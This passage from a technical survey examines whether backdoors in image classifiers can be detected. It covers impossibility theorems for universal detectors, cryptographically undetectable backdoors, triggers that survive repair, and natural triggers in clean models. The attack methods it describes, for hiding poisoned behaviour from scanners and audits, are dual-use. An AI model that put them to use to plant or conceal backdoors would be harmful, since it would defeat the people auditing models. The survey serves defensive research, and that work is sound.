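The negative half also requires that the attacker acted only through the data. If someone tampered with the training code, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did, the dataset is clean and any evidence could only be in the model. Comparing two clean-looking datasets then cannot show whether the two models differ.

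### No detector for every attack

Pichler and colleagues turned detection into a statistical test. Clean training examples, each a picture with its label, come from a distribution $P_0$. The attacker replaces each example with probability $\gamma$ by one from another distribution $P_b$, so the poisoned data follow

$$P_1=(1-\gamma)P_0+\gamma P_b .$$

A fair coin decides whether the training set of $N$ examples is clean or poisoned. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and has to say which it was. Its error is

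$$R=\tfrac12\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean}]+\tfrac12\Pr[\text{no alarm}\mid\text{poisoned}],$$

which is 1/2 for random guessing. A universal detector must keep $R$ below some limit $r$ for every permitted pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$. To keep the task from being hopeless from the start, Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that differ a lot. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, has to be at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is small.

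They then made the detector's job much easier by giving it the training data and exact knowledge of $P_0$. Even so, if $\beta$ is above zero and there are infinitely many possible examples, no universal detector does better than guessing. If the set $\mathcal X$ of possible examples (the "alphabet") is finite, a universal detector needs at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2r}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2r)^2}{4}+\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big)\ln\frac{1}{2r}}$$

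training examples, which grows roughly as the square root of $\beta|\mathcal X|$. By the argument about retraining, an auditor who has only the model can't do better.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that all $K$ possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list of $\beta K$ of them and draws every poisoned example from this list. To anyone who doesn't know the list, the poisoned data look like clean data until examples repeat too often. Such repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length.

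With a permitted error of 10 percent and $\beta=0.001$, a universal detector for CIFAR-10 would need at least $10^{3697}$ training pictures, and the dataset has 50,000. Among the datasets that Pichler and colleagues considered, only small tables can easily meet the bound. One such table has four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, and its bound is about 59 examples. Their companion theorem guarantees that a detector exists once $N$ is large compared with the square of $|\mathcal X|$, but for the iris table this would take more than $10^{13}$ examples. The two theorems therefore leave open whether a universal detector exists even for that table.

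Scanners can still catch backdoors, because the theorem means only that each detector is defeated by some combination of clean data and attack, and that combination can differ from one detector to the next. Suppose a detector with access to the training data is also given $P_b$, and $\beta=0.001$. There is then a set of examples that contains at least 99.9 percent of the poisoned distribution and at most 0.1 percent of the clean one. In 50,000 training examples, a clean dataset would have on average no more than 50 from this set, and a dataset with 1 percent poison about 500 or more, so the detector can tell them apart by counting. Detection is hard in the theorem only because the detector isn't given $P_b$ and so can't identify which examples to count.

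Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with 150 points in a plane, drawn from two classes. Their detector projects the points onto a fixed line and checks whether the result looks normal. An attacker who knows the line can replace about half of the points in a way that shifts the trained classifier's boundary but barely changes the projection. The test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24), although a projection onto the perpendicular line would have clearly shown the poisoned points.

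The theorem does not rule out a detector that works only for real photographs, because the proof treats every arrangement of pixels as equally likely, and nearly all of these arrangements are noise. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned data to produce a working backdoor. A real attacker has less freedom, because the trigger must work and the model must stay accurate. Pichler and colleagues conclude only that detectors must build in assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also complained in 2024 that almost all papers on defences tested only poisoned models and reported no false alarm rates. Some newer tests, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, do include clean models.

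Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found a restriction on the attacker that makes a related task possible. Their defender sees the model and a single input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger of a backdoor. The attacker may change the model in any way that affects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, but the method must work for a trigger drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original model. With unlimited computing power, the best defender then wins with probability

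$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{VC})\big),$$

where the VC dimension measures how rich the family of possible models is, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. So detection is reliable if the backdoor affects few enough inputs.

Without the restriction, the attacker can exploit a symmetry between planted and natural exceptions. Suppose each model in a family answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can start with the model that answers "yes" to the trigger, then insert a backdoor by moving the "yes" to a random input. The result is another model of the same kind, so the defender can only guess whether it has been tampered with.

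### Backdoors protected by cryptography

The results so far allow detectors unlimited computing power. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that must finish in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer which few digits of the application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

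Write $h$ for an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ for one with a backdoor. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every algorithm $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem size. The probabilities include the randomness of training, so the comparison is between two ways of producing models.

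Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems. The first covers a detector that can query the model but not inspect it. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which nearly all cryptography requires), then every training procedure has a version that plants an undetectable backdoor. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. The second covers a detector that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier feature models, a kind of network with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. An efficient detector for these backdoors would solve those lattice problems, whose difficulty much of modern cryptography relies on.

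Trigger-inversion scanners are efficient algorithms, so if someone ran one on models covered by the second theorem, the recovered patterns and anomaly indices would have practically the same distribution whether or not the models had a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues write that using their backdoors takes a secret key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit natural adversarial examples. Their backdoors also need a far smaller change to the input, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for an input with $d$ numbers and a small $\varepsilon>0$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for natural ones. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388, while $d^{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$ is about 3.3.

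Both contrasts are weaker than they look. The $\sqrt d$ comes from theorems in high-dimensional geometry, which guarantee that most inputs lie within about that distance of a decision boundary. The boundary can be much closer, and in ordinary networks it often is. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the universal perturbations of 2016 had a Euclidean length of at most about 15 on pictures of this size.

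The key gives its owner an advantage only if nobody can find an equally good change without it. This holds if the honest training procedure yields models with no adversarial examples. Finding one would then expose the backdoor, so undetectability implies that nobody can do so efficiently. But if honestly trained models also have adversarial examples, an ordinary search may work just as well as the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently outperform its owner. That backdoor also closely resembles a universal perturbation, because the key is a single pattern that the attacker adds to any input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the pattern and reuse it.

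The 2022 theorem about fully visible models covers only simple networks whose first layer stays random. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. However, they compare the backdoored model with a clean one that has noise added to its weights, not with honestly trained models in general. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for a restricted class of deep networks, even a detector with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of finding the backdoor. But their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, so it isn't the kind of trigger scanners look for. A proof for ordinary trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) lists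 as an open problem.

### What a detector has to assume

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who acts only through the labels of poisoned training data can't get cryptographic protection. Such an attacker can plant a rule for which inputs count as triggered only if the training run can learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

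Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using a secret key, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50 percent, which is chance. But the defender in these tests had examples of triggered inputs. An auditor who has only a model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor has a harder task, which the theorem doesn't cover.

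Each of the negative results identifies a different power that the attacker must not have if detection is to work.

| Work | What the detector has | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) | The training data | The trigger differs from natural features in some known way, for example by being the strongest |
| Pichler and colleagues (2024) | The training data and exact knowledge of clean data | The attacker can't choose freely among all attacks after seeing the detector, or the clean data have helpful structure |
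| Christiano and colleagues (2024) | The model and one input to judge | The attacker's method has to work for a randomly drawn trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | The model's answers, or all its weights | The attacker can't use cryptography to hide changes to the model or to the random numbers used in training |

Practical tests make such assumptions through their choice of attacks. Yu and colleagues, for instance, averaged results over attacks that other researchers had published, most of them designed without that scanner in mind. A high detection rate in such a test is compatible with all of these theorems. It is useful evidence that the scanner will catch an attacker who copies a published method, but much weaker evidence that it will catch one who studies the scanner first.

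The theorems prove that some attack or some dataset will mislead a detector, but not how often an ordinary clean model will. That rate depends on how often training on real photographs produces small natural triggers, which researchers can only find out by measuring.

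## Experiments on models whose planted trigger is known

Researchers who poison a model themselves know which trigger a scan should find, so they can test whether the model responds only to that trigger or to other patterns as well. They can also apply the trigger to a clean model to see whether it works without poisoning.

### Alternative triggers in poisoned models

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone with a poisoned model but without its trigger or training data could control it as well as the attacker can. They used three published attacks to poison classifiers that sort ImageNet photographs into two or five classes. The planted trigger was a small patch of random colours.

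They looked for new triggers by eye. Adversarial changes to an ordinary network usually look like noise to people, so they first turned each model into a smoothed one. The smoothed model adds random noise to a picture $x$ many times, cleans each noisy copy with a denoising network $D$, and returns the most frequent answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_\eta\big[k(D(x+\eta))=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

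Large adversarial changes to a smoothed model's input images tend to contain shapes and colours that people can recognize. With the poisoned models, the changes contained dense spots of colour, mostly similar to the trigger's colours. A person then picked a spot and made a patch from it, either by cropping it out or by filling a square with one of its colours.

The resulting patches worked better than the planted trigger on all six models. On the two-class models they succeeded on 94 to 99.8 percent of pictures, compared with 90 to 94 percent for the planted trigger. On the five-class models they succeeded on 68 to 89 percent, compared with 59 to 75 percent. Patches cropped at random from the same altered pictures reached only 8 to 20 percent, and an automated method that models a distribution of triggers reached 36 to 65 percent. The comparison probably overstates the new patches' advantage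 slightly, because it seems to use the best of several patches for each model and the tests had only 50 or 200 pictures. Even so, the planted trigger clearly wasn't the only pattern that worked, or the most effective one.

Sun and colleagues then tested TrojAI models, whose exact triggers they didn't know. They sampled 20 poisoned models from each of the first four rounds, leaving out those with photo filters as triggers. Their patches succeeded on 98.8 percent of pictures in the first round and 82.2 percent in the fourth, where the attacks were more complex.

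These patches might be ordinary adversarial patches that have nothing to do with poisoning, since the toaster patch of 2017 works on a clean model. The researchers raised this objection themselves and tried the same procedure on clean models, but it failed on the clean ImageNet classifiers they tested. A small user study compared poisoned and clean models more directly. Five people with basic knowledge of machine learning used the smoothed models to examine 50 classifiers from the easiest TrojAI round. Their patches succeeded on 97 percent of pictures when the model was poisoned and 6 percent when it was clean, and they correctly judged whether a model was poisoned 89 percent of the time. A second group, which worked without smoothing, was right 68 percent of the time. A third group, which saw only maps of the image regions that mattered to the model, was right 52 percent of the time, which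 is close to guessing.

These results are good evidence that planting one trigger creates others. The new triggers seem related to the planted one, since they mostly share its colours. The models may have learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, such as "a patch of strong colour in this range means the target class". A colour rule can't be the whole explanation, though. In one experiment, which used a black and white trigger on a model that had to recognize pandas, no clear spots of colour appeared, yet patches cropped from the altered pictures succeeded on 83 and 89 percent of pictures, compared with 76 percent for the planted trigger.

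The control shows only that people who search by eye for suspicious spots don't find working patches in clean models. An optimizer that searches for a patch directly can find one, as happened with the toaster patch.

### What remains after a repair

If a poisoned model responds to many trigger patterns, a repair that removes the planted one may leave the others working. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) that this usually happens.

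Their argument concerns the last step of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, which has 512 numbers in their networks. The last layer then computes a score $w_j\cdot\varphi(x)+b_j$ for each class $j$. Let $\bar\varphi_{\text{trig}}$ and $\bar\varphi_{\text{clean}}$ be the average features of pictures with and without the planted trigger. The trigger moves the features, on average, in the direction

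$$u=\frac{\bar\varphi_{\text{trig}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{clean}}}{\|\bar\varphi_{\text{trig}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

In a poisoned model, the weights $w_t$ of the target class have a large component along $u$. Any other change to the picture that shifts the features by $\Delta$ raises the target class's score by $w_t\cdot\Delta$, which is large if $\Delta$ points along $u$, whatever the change looks like in pixels. Many different changes can produce such a shift, because the network compresses a small colour picture of 3,072 numbers into 512 features. Retraining a model to ignore the planted trigger brings the features of triggered pictures back towards those of clean pictures, but it may leave $w_t$ nearly unchanged. If so, other changes that shift the features along $u$ can still raise the target class's score.

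Abad and colleagues confirmed that $u$ captures what the trigger does to a poisoned CIFAR-10 model by moving the features of 100 clean pictures directly along $u$. The average probability of the target class rose from 7 percent to about 90 percent at six tenths of the distance that the trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100 percent at the full distance.

They describe the argument as a proof that alternative triggers are inevitable, but it is informal and depends on assumptions about how large the components are. A bigger problem is that much of it also applies to clean models. Every class in such a network has a weight vector, and shifting the features along that vector raises the class's score. They also define the "backdoor region" as all feature lists that the model assigns to the target class, including those of genuine pictures of that class, so any successful targeted attack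 reaches it. The direction $u$ helps single out the backdoor only if it differs from the direction towards genuine pictures of the target class.

Their measurements have a similar gap. They planted four kinds of trigger in two types of network on three datasets. They then searched separately for a change to each picture that reached the target class while moving the features along $u$. With changes capped at 32 of 255 brightness levels, the search succeeded on 63 to 100 percent of pictures. Next, they retrained four of the CIFAR-10 models with BAN and NAD, two published methods meant to erase a backdoor.

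After BAN, the planted triggers worked on 9 to 21 percent of pictures and the new changes on 74 to 87 percent. After NAD, the figures were 8 to 10 percent and 63 to 85 percent. The researchers also retrained CIFAR-10 models on the altered pictures with correct labels. For three of the four kinds of trigger, a new search capped at 8 levels still found changes that worked on 95 to 99 percent of pictures. For the fourth kind, whose trigger differs from picture to picture, the changes worked on 10 percent in one type of network and 76 percent in the other.

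Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on a clean model. They tried the planted triggers on clean models, where the triggers worked no better than chance, but that result doesn't show whether the new changes would work there. Changes tailored to each picture are the easiest kind of adversarial attack, and networks trained in the ordinary way are known to be vulnerable to them. An ordinary targeted search that ignored $u$ did almost as well on the unrepaired models. With a cap of 8 levels, it succeeded on 97 to 99 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures for the same three kinds of trigger. The high success rates after repair may therefore come partly or even mostly from natural vulnerability. Abad and colleagues also leave for later work the single fixed patterns that scanners look for.

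When they searched for changes that only had to make a poisoned model wrong, the target class was among the classes where pictures ended up least often. InverTune, by contrast, identifies a suspected target class by assuming that untargeted perturbations lead there. Both can be right, since InverTune computes one perturbation for all pictures and works on CLIP models, while they computed a separate change for each picture and used small networks. But an auditor can't conclude that a model is clean just because untargeted perturbations don't lead mostly to one class.

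An earlier experiment included the missing control. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, poisoned CIFAR-10 models with seven published attacks and repaired them with six methods. Before the repairs, the planted triggers worked on 98 percent of pictures on average. Four of the methods reduced this average to between 2 and 7 percent. The repair based on Neural Cleanse left four of the seven triggers exactly as effective as before, presumably because Neural Cleanse hadn't flagged those models.

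They then kept each planted trigger and added one universal perturbation to it, which could change each pixel by up to 5 percent of the brightness range (about 13 of 255 levels). After the four stronger repairs, the altered triggers worked on 85 to 96 percent of pictures on average. The results of the same procedure on clean models cast doubt on whether these rates reflect a revived backdoor.

| Network and pictures | Success on clean models (%) | Success on repaired models (%) |
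|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-18, German traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 |

The clean models were never trained to respond to the planted triggers, so the middle column mostly measures an ordinary universal perturbation. The average success rate on clean models is more than three quarters of the rate on repaired models, so at most the remaining 17.6 percentage points can come from what is left of the backdoor. The right-hand column makes this gap look a little too large, because it includes models that the weaker methods had barely repaired. With only the four stronger repairs, the CIFAR-10 average for ResNet-18 is about 92 percent, or 7 points above the clean model.

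Zhu and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired models. In each layer $l$ of the poisoned model, they picked the units that reacted most to the trigger. They then measured how similar the activity of these units was in two models shown the same triggered pictures. If $S^{(l)}_{R}$ is the similarity between the repaired and the poisoned model, and $S^{(l)}_{C}$ the similarity between a clean and the poisoned model, their coefficient is

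$$\rho=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{S^{(l)}_{R}-S^{(l)}_{C}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. It is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the poisoned one. It stayed well above 0 even after repairs that had almost disabled the planted trigger, and for most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were easier to attack again.

This correlation is some evidence that part of the backdoor survives, but it is limited evidence on its own. A repaired model starts from the poisoned model's weights, so it would resemble that model more than a separately trained clean model does even if the backdoor were gone. The repairs also used only 5 percent of the clean data, which may have made the models more fragile in general. A clean model put through the same repair would have been a better comparison.

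### Moving patterns between clean and poisoned models

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, compared clean and poisoned models in both directions. Their search works like Neural Cleanse, except that it looks only for the mask and takes the colours from a photograph, which they call the canvas:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot x_{\text{canvas}}.$$

The search therefore chooses which pieces of the photograph to paste onto other pictures so that the model assigns those pictures to class $y$. They repeated the search with several photographs for each class, kept the most effective pattern and trimmed it to a fixed size. They defined the pattern's predictive power as the share of other pictures it sends to $y$, divided by the model's accuracy on genuine pictures of $y$.

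On clean ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, patterns covering 5 percent of the image had an average predictive power of about 60 percent. Many contained recognizable pieces of the object. In a variant of the search, the pattern for "deer" showed mainly antlers, which Khaddaj and colleagues used two years later as an example of a trigger nobody had planted. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models trained on clean data may also have "backdoors", with these patterns as their triggers.

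The size of the patterns made a large difference. Patterns trimmed to 1 percent of the picture had close to zero predictive power on clean models. The researchers then used Gu and colleagues' attack to plant a trigger for each CIFAR-10 class in turn. In the poisoned models, patterns of 1 percent were highly predictive, and the ones shown looked much like the planted trigger.

They also tried the patterns from each kind of model on the other kind. Patterns from clean models always worked on poisoned models, but patterns from poisoned models didn't work on clean ones. This asymmetry makes sense if a poisoned model learns the same features of airplanes and deer as a clean model, plus a rule about the trigger that the clean model lacks.

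The asymmetry suggests testing a suspicious pattern on a second model trained for the same task. But the evidence comes from one network type, one simple attack and one dataset of small pictures. The sharp difference between 1 and 5 percent also depends on restricting the patterns to pieces of photographs. Pixel, which chooses its own colours, found some patterns covering around 1 percent of the picture that worked on a clean ImageNet model.

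It is also unclear whether patterns found by such freer searches transfer between models as reliably. Zhao and colleagues argue that universal perturbations exploit regions of the input space that a model has learned poorly, whereas their own patterns reflect what it has learned well. When they let the search alter the photograph too, the ImageNet patterns lost their recognizable shapes and mostly moved to the corners of the picture. If poorly learned regions differ between models, a natural pattern found by an unrestricted search may work on one model and fail on another, just as a planted trigger would.

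### The trigger on a clean model

Wang and Zhao turned the comparison with a clean model into a requirement for triggers, which the usual two conditions for a backdoor don't include. Let $k$ be the decision of a clean model for the same task, and let $p_0=\Pr[k(x)=t]$ be the share of ordinary pictures that it assigns to the target class. They call a trigger $\tau$ "weak" if

$$\Pr\big[k(x\oplus\tau)=t\big]\ \le\ p_0+\epsilon_t,$$

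where the margin $\epsilon_t$ is typically 0.1. With ten equally common classes, $p_0$ is about 10 percent, so a weak trigger may raise the target class's share to at most about 20 percent. They call the rise above $p_0$ the trigger-induced target gain. A trigger with a large gain on clean models would work to some extent without any backdoor.

Wang and Zhao used this test to examine backdoor attacks on distillation, which means training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Someone who downloads a poisoned teacher and distils it may end up with a poisoned student. Two earlier attacks, ADBA and SCAR, compute their triggers by optimization, and Wang and Zhao suspected that these triggers would have worked on clean students anyway.

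For ADBA on CIFAR-10, the suspicion was largely right. The trigger sent 94.4 percent of pictures to the target class in a clean teacher and 97.6 percent in the poisoned one, so poisoning added about 3 points. In clean students, the trigger worked on 85 to 97 percent of pictures. Wang and Zhao compared nine pairs of students, each with one student distilled from the clean teacher and one from the poisoned teacher. In six pairs, the trigger worked better on the clean student. An experimenter who measured only the poisoned students would have found an attack success rate of 90 to 97 percent and concluded that the backdoor had passed to them.

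The same attack gave very different results on larger pictures from 50 ImageNet classes, where the trigger had almost no effect on clean models, with a gain of 6 points or less. It worked on 90.1 percent of pictures in the poisoned teacher, but that teacher's accuracy on clean pictures was only 27.3 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for the clean teacher. The gain in the poisoned teacher was 17.6 points, which implies that it assigned roughly 70 percent of pictures to the target class without the trigger. Most of the 90.1 percent was therefore due to the damaged model's bias towards the target class.

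Wang and Zhao also varied the strength of the triggers. A heavier penalty weakens ADBA's trigger, and a higher cap strengthens SCAR's. The next table shows the gain on a clean CIFAR-10 teacher beside the success rate on CIFAR-10 students distilled from the attacker's teacher. The ranges cover three distillation methods.

| Trigger | Gain on a clean teacher (points) | Success on the attacker's students (%) |
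|---|---|---|
| ADBA, penalty 0.1 | 85.1 | 90–93 |
| ADBA, penalty 0.5 | 71.4 | 86–88 |
| ADBA, penalty 1 | 55.3 | 76–83 |
| ADBA, penalty 10 | 0.0 | 7–19 |
| SCAR (simplified), cap of 8 levels | 14.4 | 4–5 |
| SCAR (simplified), cap of 16 levels | 69.7 | 30–34 |
| SCAR (simplified), cap of 24 levels | 88.0 | 61–69 |
| SCAR (simplified), cap of 32 levels | 89.8 | 84–88 |

In both attacks, the students responded strongly only to triggers that already worked well on a clean teacher. SCAR is designed to produce a trigger that has no effect on the teacher but works on the students, and in these tests the trigger worked on the altered teacher for only about 1.5 percent of pictures. Wang and Zhao conclude that the students respond to the trigger as a clean network ordinarily responds to a strong universal perturbation, and that only the teacher is unusual. When they replaced the trigger with a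 weak one, it worked on the students for about 2 percent of pictures.

The conclusion about SCAR is less secure than the one about ADBA. Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version of SCAR that leaves out its most computationally demanding step, which takes over 20 hours on a powerful graphics card, and the full attack might pass on something more. But SCAR's own designers found that it failed completely with a plain patch as the trigger, which supports the same conclusion. ADBA's code isn't public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. They also had an interest in the outcome, because they were presenting a rival attack, BackWeak.

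BackWeak's own triggers had gains of 1 to 5 points on clean models and worked on over 99.9 percent of pictures in the poisoned teachers. A simpler trigger, an unoptimized white square of 5 by 5 pixels, had a gain of 0.6 points on the clean CIFAR-10 teacher and worked on 98.5 percent of pictures in the poisoned one, so practically all of its effect came from the planting.

If a pattern works on a clean model, a backdoor isn't needed to explain its effect. Failure on a clean model is less conclusive, because the pattern may be a planted trigger or may exploit a natural weakness that only the suspect model has. Universal perturbations often carry over from one network to another, so many natural weaknesses are shared, but not all. Trying the pattern on several clean models reduces the risk of a wrong answer but doesn't remove it.

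In these experiments the researchers knew which trigger the attacker had used, so they could test directly whether it worked without the backdoor. A pattern recovered by a scanner raises an extra concern, because the scanner optimized it on the suspect model and it may have picked up quirks of that model.

### Universal perturbations as planted triggers

The test on a clean model is also inconclusive when an attacker deliberately plants a universal perturbation as the trigger. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes this idea and is an early version of the work that later papers usually cite as Zhong and colleagues (2020). Liao, Zhong and colleagues experimented mainly on German traffic signs, trying to make the model mistake one kind of sign for another with changes of at most 10 brightness levels.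 Triggers based on universal perturbations usually succeeded on over 90 percent of pictures, while a regular grid of dots with the same limit stayed below 90 percent.

Liao and colleagues point out that a trigger made from a universal perturbation only has to move images closer to the target class, even if it doesn't work on a clean model, because training on poisoned data teaches the model to associate the trigger with that class. The final success rate therefore comes partly from the model's natural sensitivity to the perturbation and partly from the planted backdoor, in proportions that depend on how strong the perturbation was before training.

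Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, give an idea of how much a network's natural vulnerability can contribute to a trigger's success. They poisoned three types of CIFAR-10 network, first with a plain coloured patch and then with a patch of the same size computed as a universal perturbation. The plain patch succeeded on 33 percent of pictures on average and the computed one on 78 percent. The attack did worst on the type of network where the perturbation had been least effective before poisoning. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, found that universal perturbations remained fairly effective triggers even with little poisoned data, which they attribute to the clean model on which they had computed the perturbation.

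Some defences rely on assumptions that are less safe when the trigger is a perturbation computed on a clean model. Fine-pruning, for example, removes units that contribute little on ordinary pictures, on the assumption that they contain the backdoor. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) explains that this may fail because the perturbation is computed using all the units, including those that classify ordinary pictures, so the backdoor needn't be in separate units. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports experiments in which such triggers were harder for two existing defences to detect. It adds that they work only on digital images, not on physical objects.

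A planted universal perturbation can have a large gain on clean models, so it can fail Wang and Zhao's test for a true trigger even though someone tampered with the model. A strong effect on clean models therefore doesn't rule out tampering.

### Planted, natural or both

Let $c$ be a pattern's success rate on clean models and $p$ its success rate on the poisoned model. If the clean and poisoned models have similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, the difference $p-c$ is a rough estimate of how much the poisoning added to the pattern's success rate.

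The white square is at one extreme. Its effect is wholly planted, since $c$ is barely above the base rate and $p$ is nearly 100 percent. The patterns that Zhao and colleagues found in clean models are at the other extreme, because they also work on poisoned models but do not depend on the poisoning. ADBA's trigger on CIFAR-10 is close to this second extreme, with $c$ at 94.4 percent and $p$ at 97.6 percent, even though an attacker used it. Natural weaknesses that training has strengthened fall between the two. The altered triggers of Zhu and colleagues probably belong in this middle group, with averages of 61.7 percent on clean models and 79.3 percent on repaired ones, as do universal perturbations that need poisoned data to become reliable.

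Scanners report a pattern's size and sometimes its success rate on the suspect model. They don't measure $c$, and neither figure they report separates the natural part from the planted part. A poisoned model can also contain both natural and planted patterns, because poisoning adds a trigger without removing the natural ones. A scan may therefore return a natural pattern, and showing that this pattern also works on clean models wouldn't rule out a backdoor in the scanned model.

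## Searches for triggers in ordinary downloaded models

A scan can return a natural trigger whether or not anyone poisoned the model. How much this matters depends on how common strong natural triggers are in the models that people download and use. Tao, Wang and colleagues, who also developed the Pixel scanner, searched for them systematically in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). They found triggers in every model they tried and concluded that an attacker may not need to poison anything. A revised version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues), appeared in 2024.

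### A definition that ignores origin

Tao and colleagues define a "backdoor vulnerability" by four properties. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs (functionality). The trigger makes it choose the intended target class (exploitability). One and the same transformation works on most pictures of the attacked classes (uniformity). And people still classify the picture as before, even if they notice the trigger (perception stability). Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the transformation that applies the trigger, $f^{(h)}$ an idealized human classifier and $\mathcal L$ a measure of classification error. The conditions are

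$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big]\le\eta,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f(g(x)),t)\big]\le\tau,\qquad \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L(f^{(h)}(g(x)),f^{(h)}(x))\big]\le\gamma,$$

with $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ all small. The second condition covers both exploitability and uniformity. Its average runs over pictures of one class, or of all classes if the trigger is universal.

The first two conditions are close to the usual definition of a backdoor, which also leaves out the model's history. Tao and colleagues omit it deliberately, and they compare these weaknesses to software vulnerabilities, which may be bugs or sabotage.

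Nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$, so in practice they replace the third condition with a limit on how far the trigger moves the picture:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),h(x)\big)\le\beta .$$

The function $h$ converts each picture into some representation, and $\Phi$ measures the distance between the two representations. They sorted eleven published attacks on image classifiers into four classes by their choice of $h$ and $\Phi$. Class I limits the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm), Class II the overall size of the pixel changes (L2), and Class III the largest change to any pixel (L∞). Class IV limits the L2 distance between features that a separate network extracts from the two pictures, which suits triggers such as photo filters.

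For each attack, they then searched clean models for a trigger of the same kind, with $\beta$ set to the size of the planted trigger. For Classes I and III, they used Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern, but let both vary from picture to picture for some attacks. For Classes II and IV, they used one network to turn the picture into features, a small trainable layer to alter those features, and another network to turn the result back into a picture.

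### Results for 54 models

The 2024 version covers 54 models. Tao and colleagues picked 20 ImageNet networks at random from the official PyTorch website and 20 CIFAR-10 networks from two popular GitHub collections, and added 14 text classifiers. The 2022 version covers 56 because it also includes two models that analyse computer programs. Both versions report 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. The main text doesn't give the success rate a trigger needed to be counted, so the individual rates are more informative than the total.

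The most striking example is a patch for VGG16, one of the PyTorch networks. It covers 0.9 percent of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and sends 93.82 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to a single class. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6 percent. In this pair of models, the natural patch is therefore smaller than the planted one, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes that natural patterns are much larger. The VGG16 patch is also stronger evidence than the small patterns found with Pixel, because those had to work on only one source class.

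The next table shows the results for universal triggers on the 20 CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and report the most successful one, so the figures would be lower for a typical target class. Random guessing would give about 10 percent.

| Class | Kind of trigger | Average success (%) | Range over models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fixed patch | 88.3 | 76–96 |
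| I | Patch that varies in place and appearance (dynamic) | 83.6 | 59–98 |
| I | Shape and colours drawn for each picture (input-aware) | 57.7 | 37–82 |
| I | Half of the picture replaced (composite) | 99.95 | 99.9–100 |
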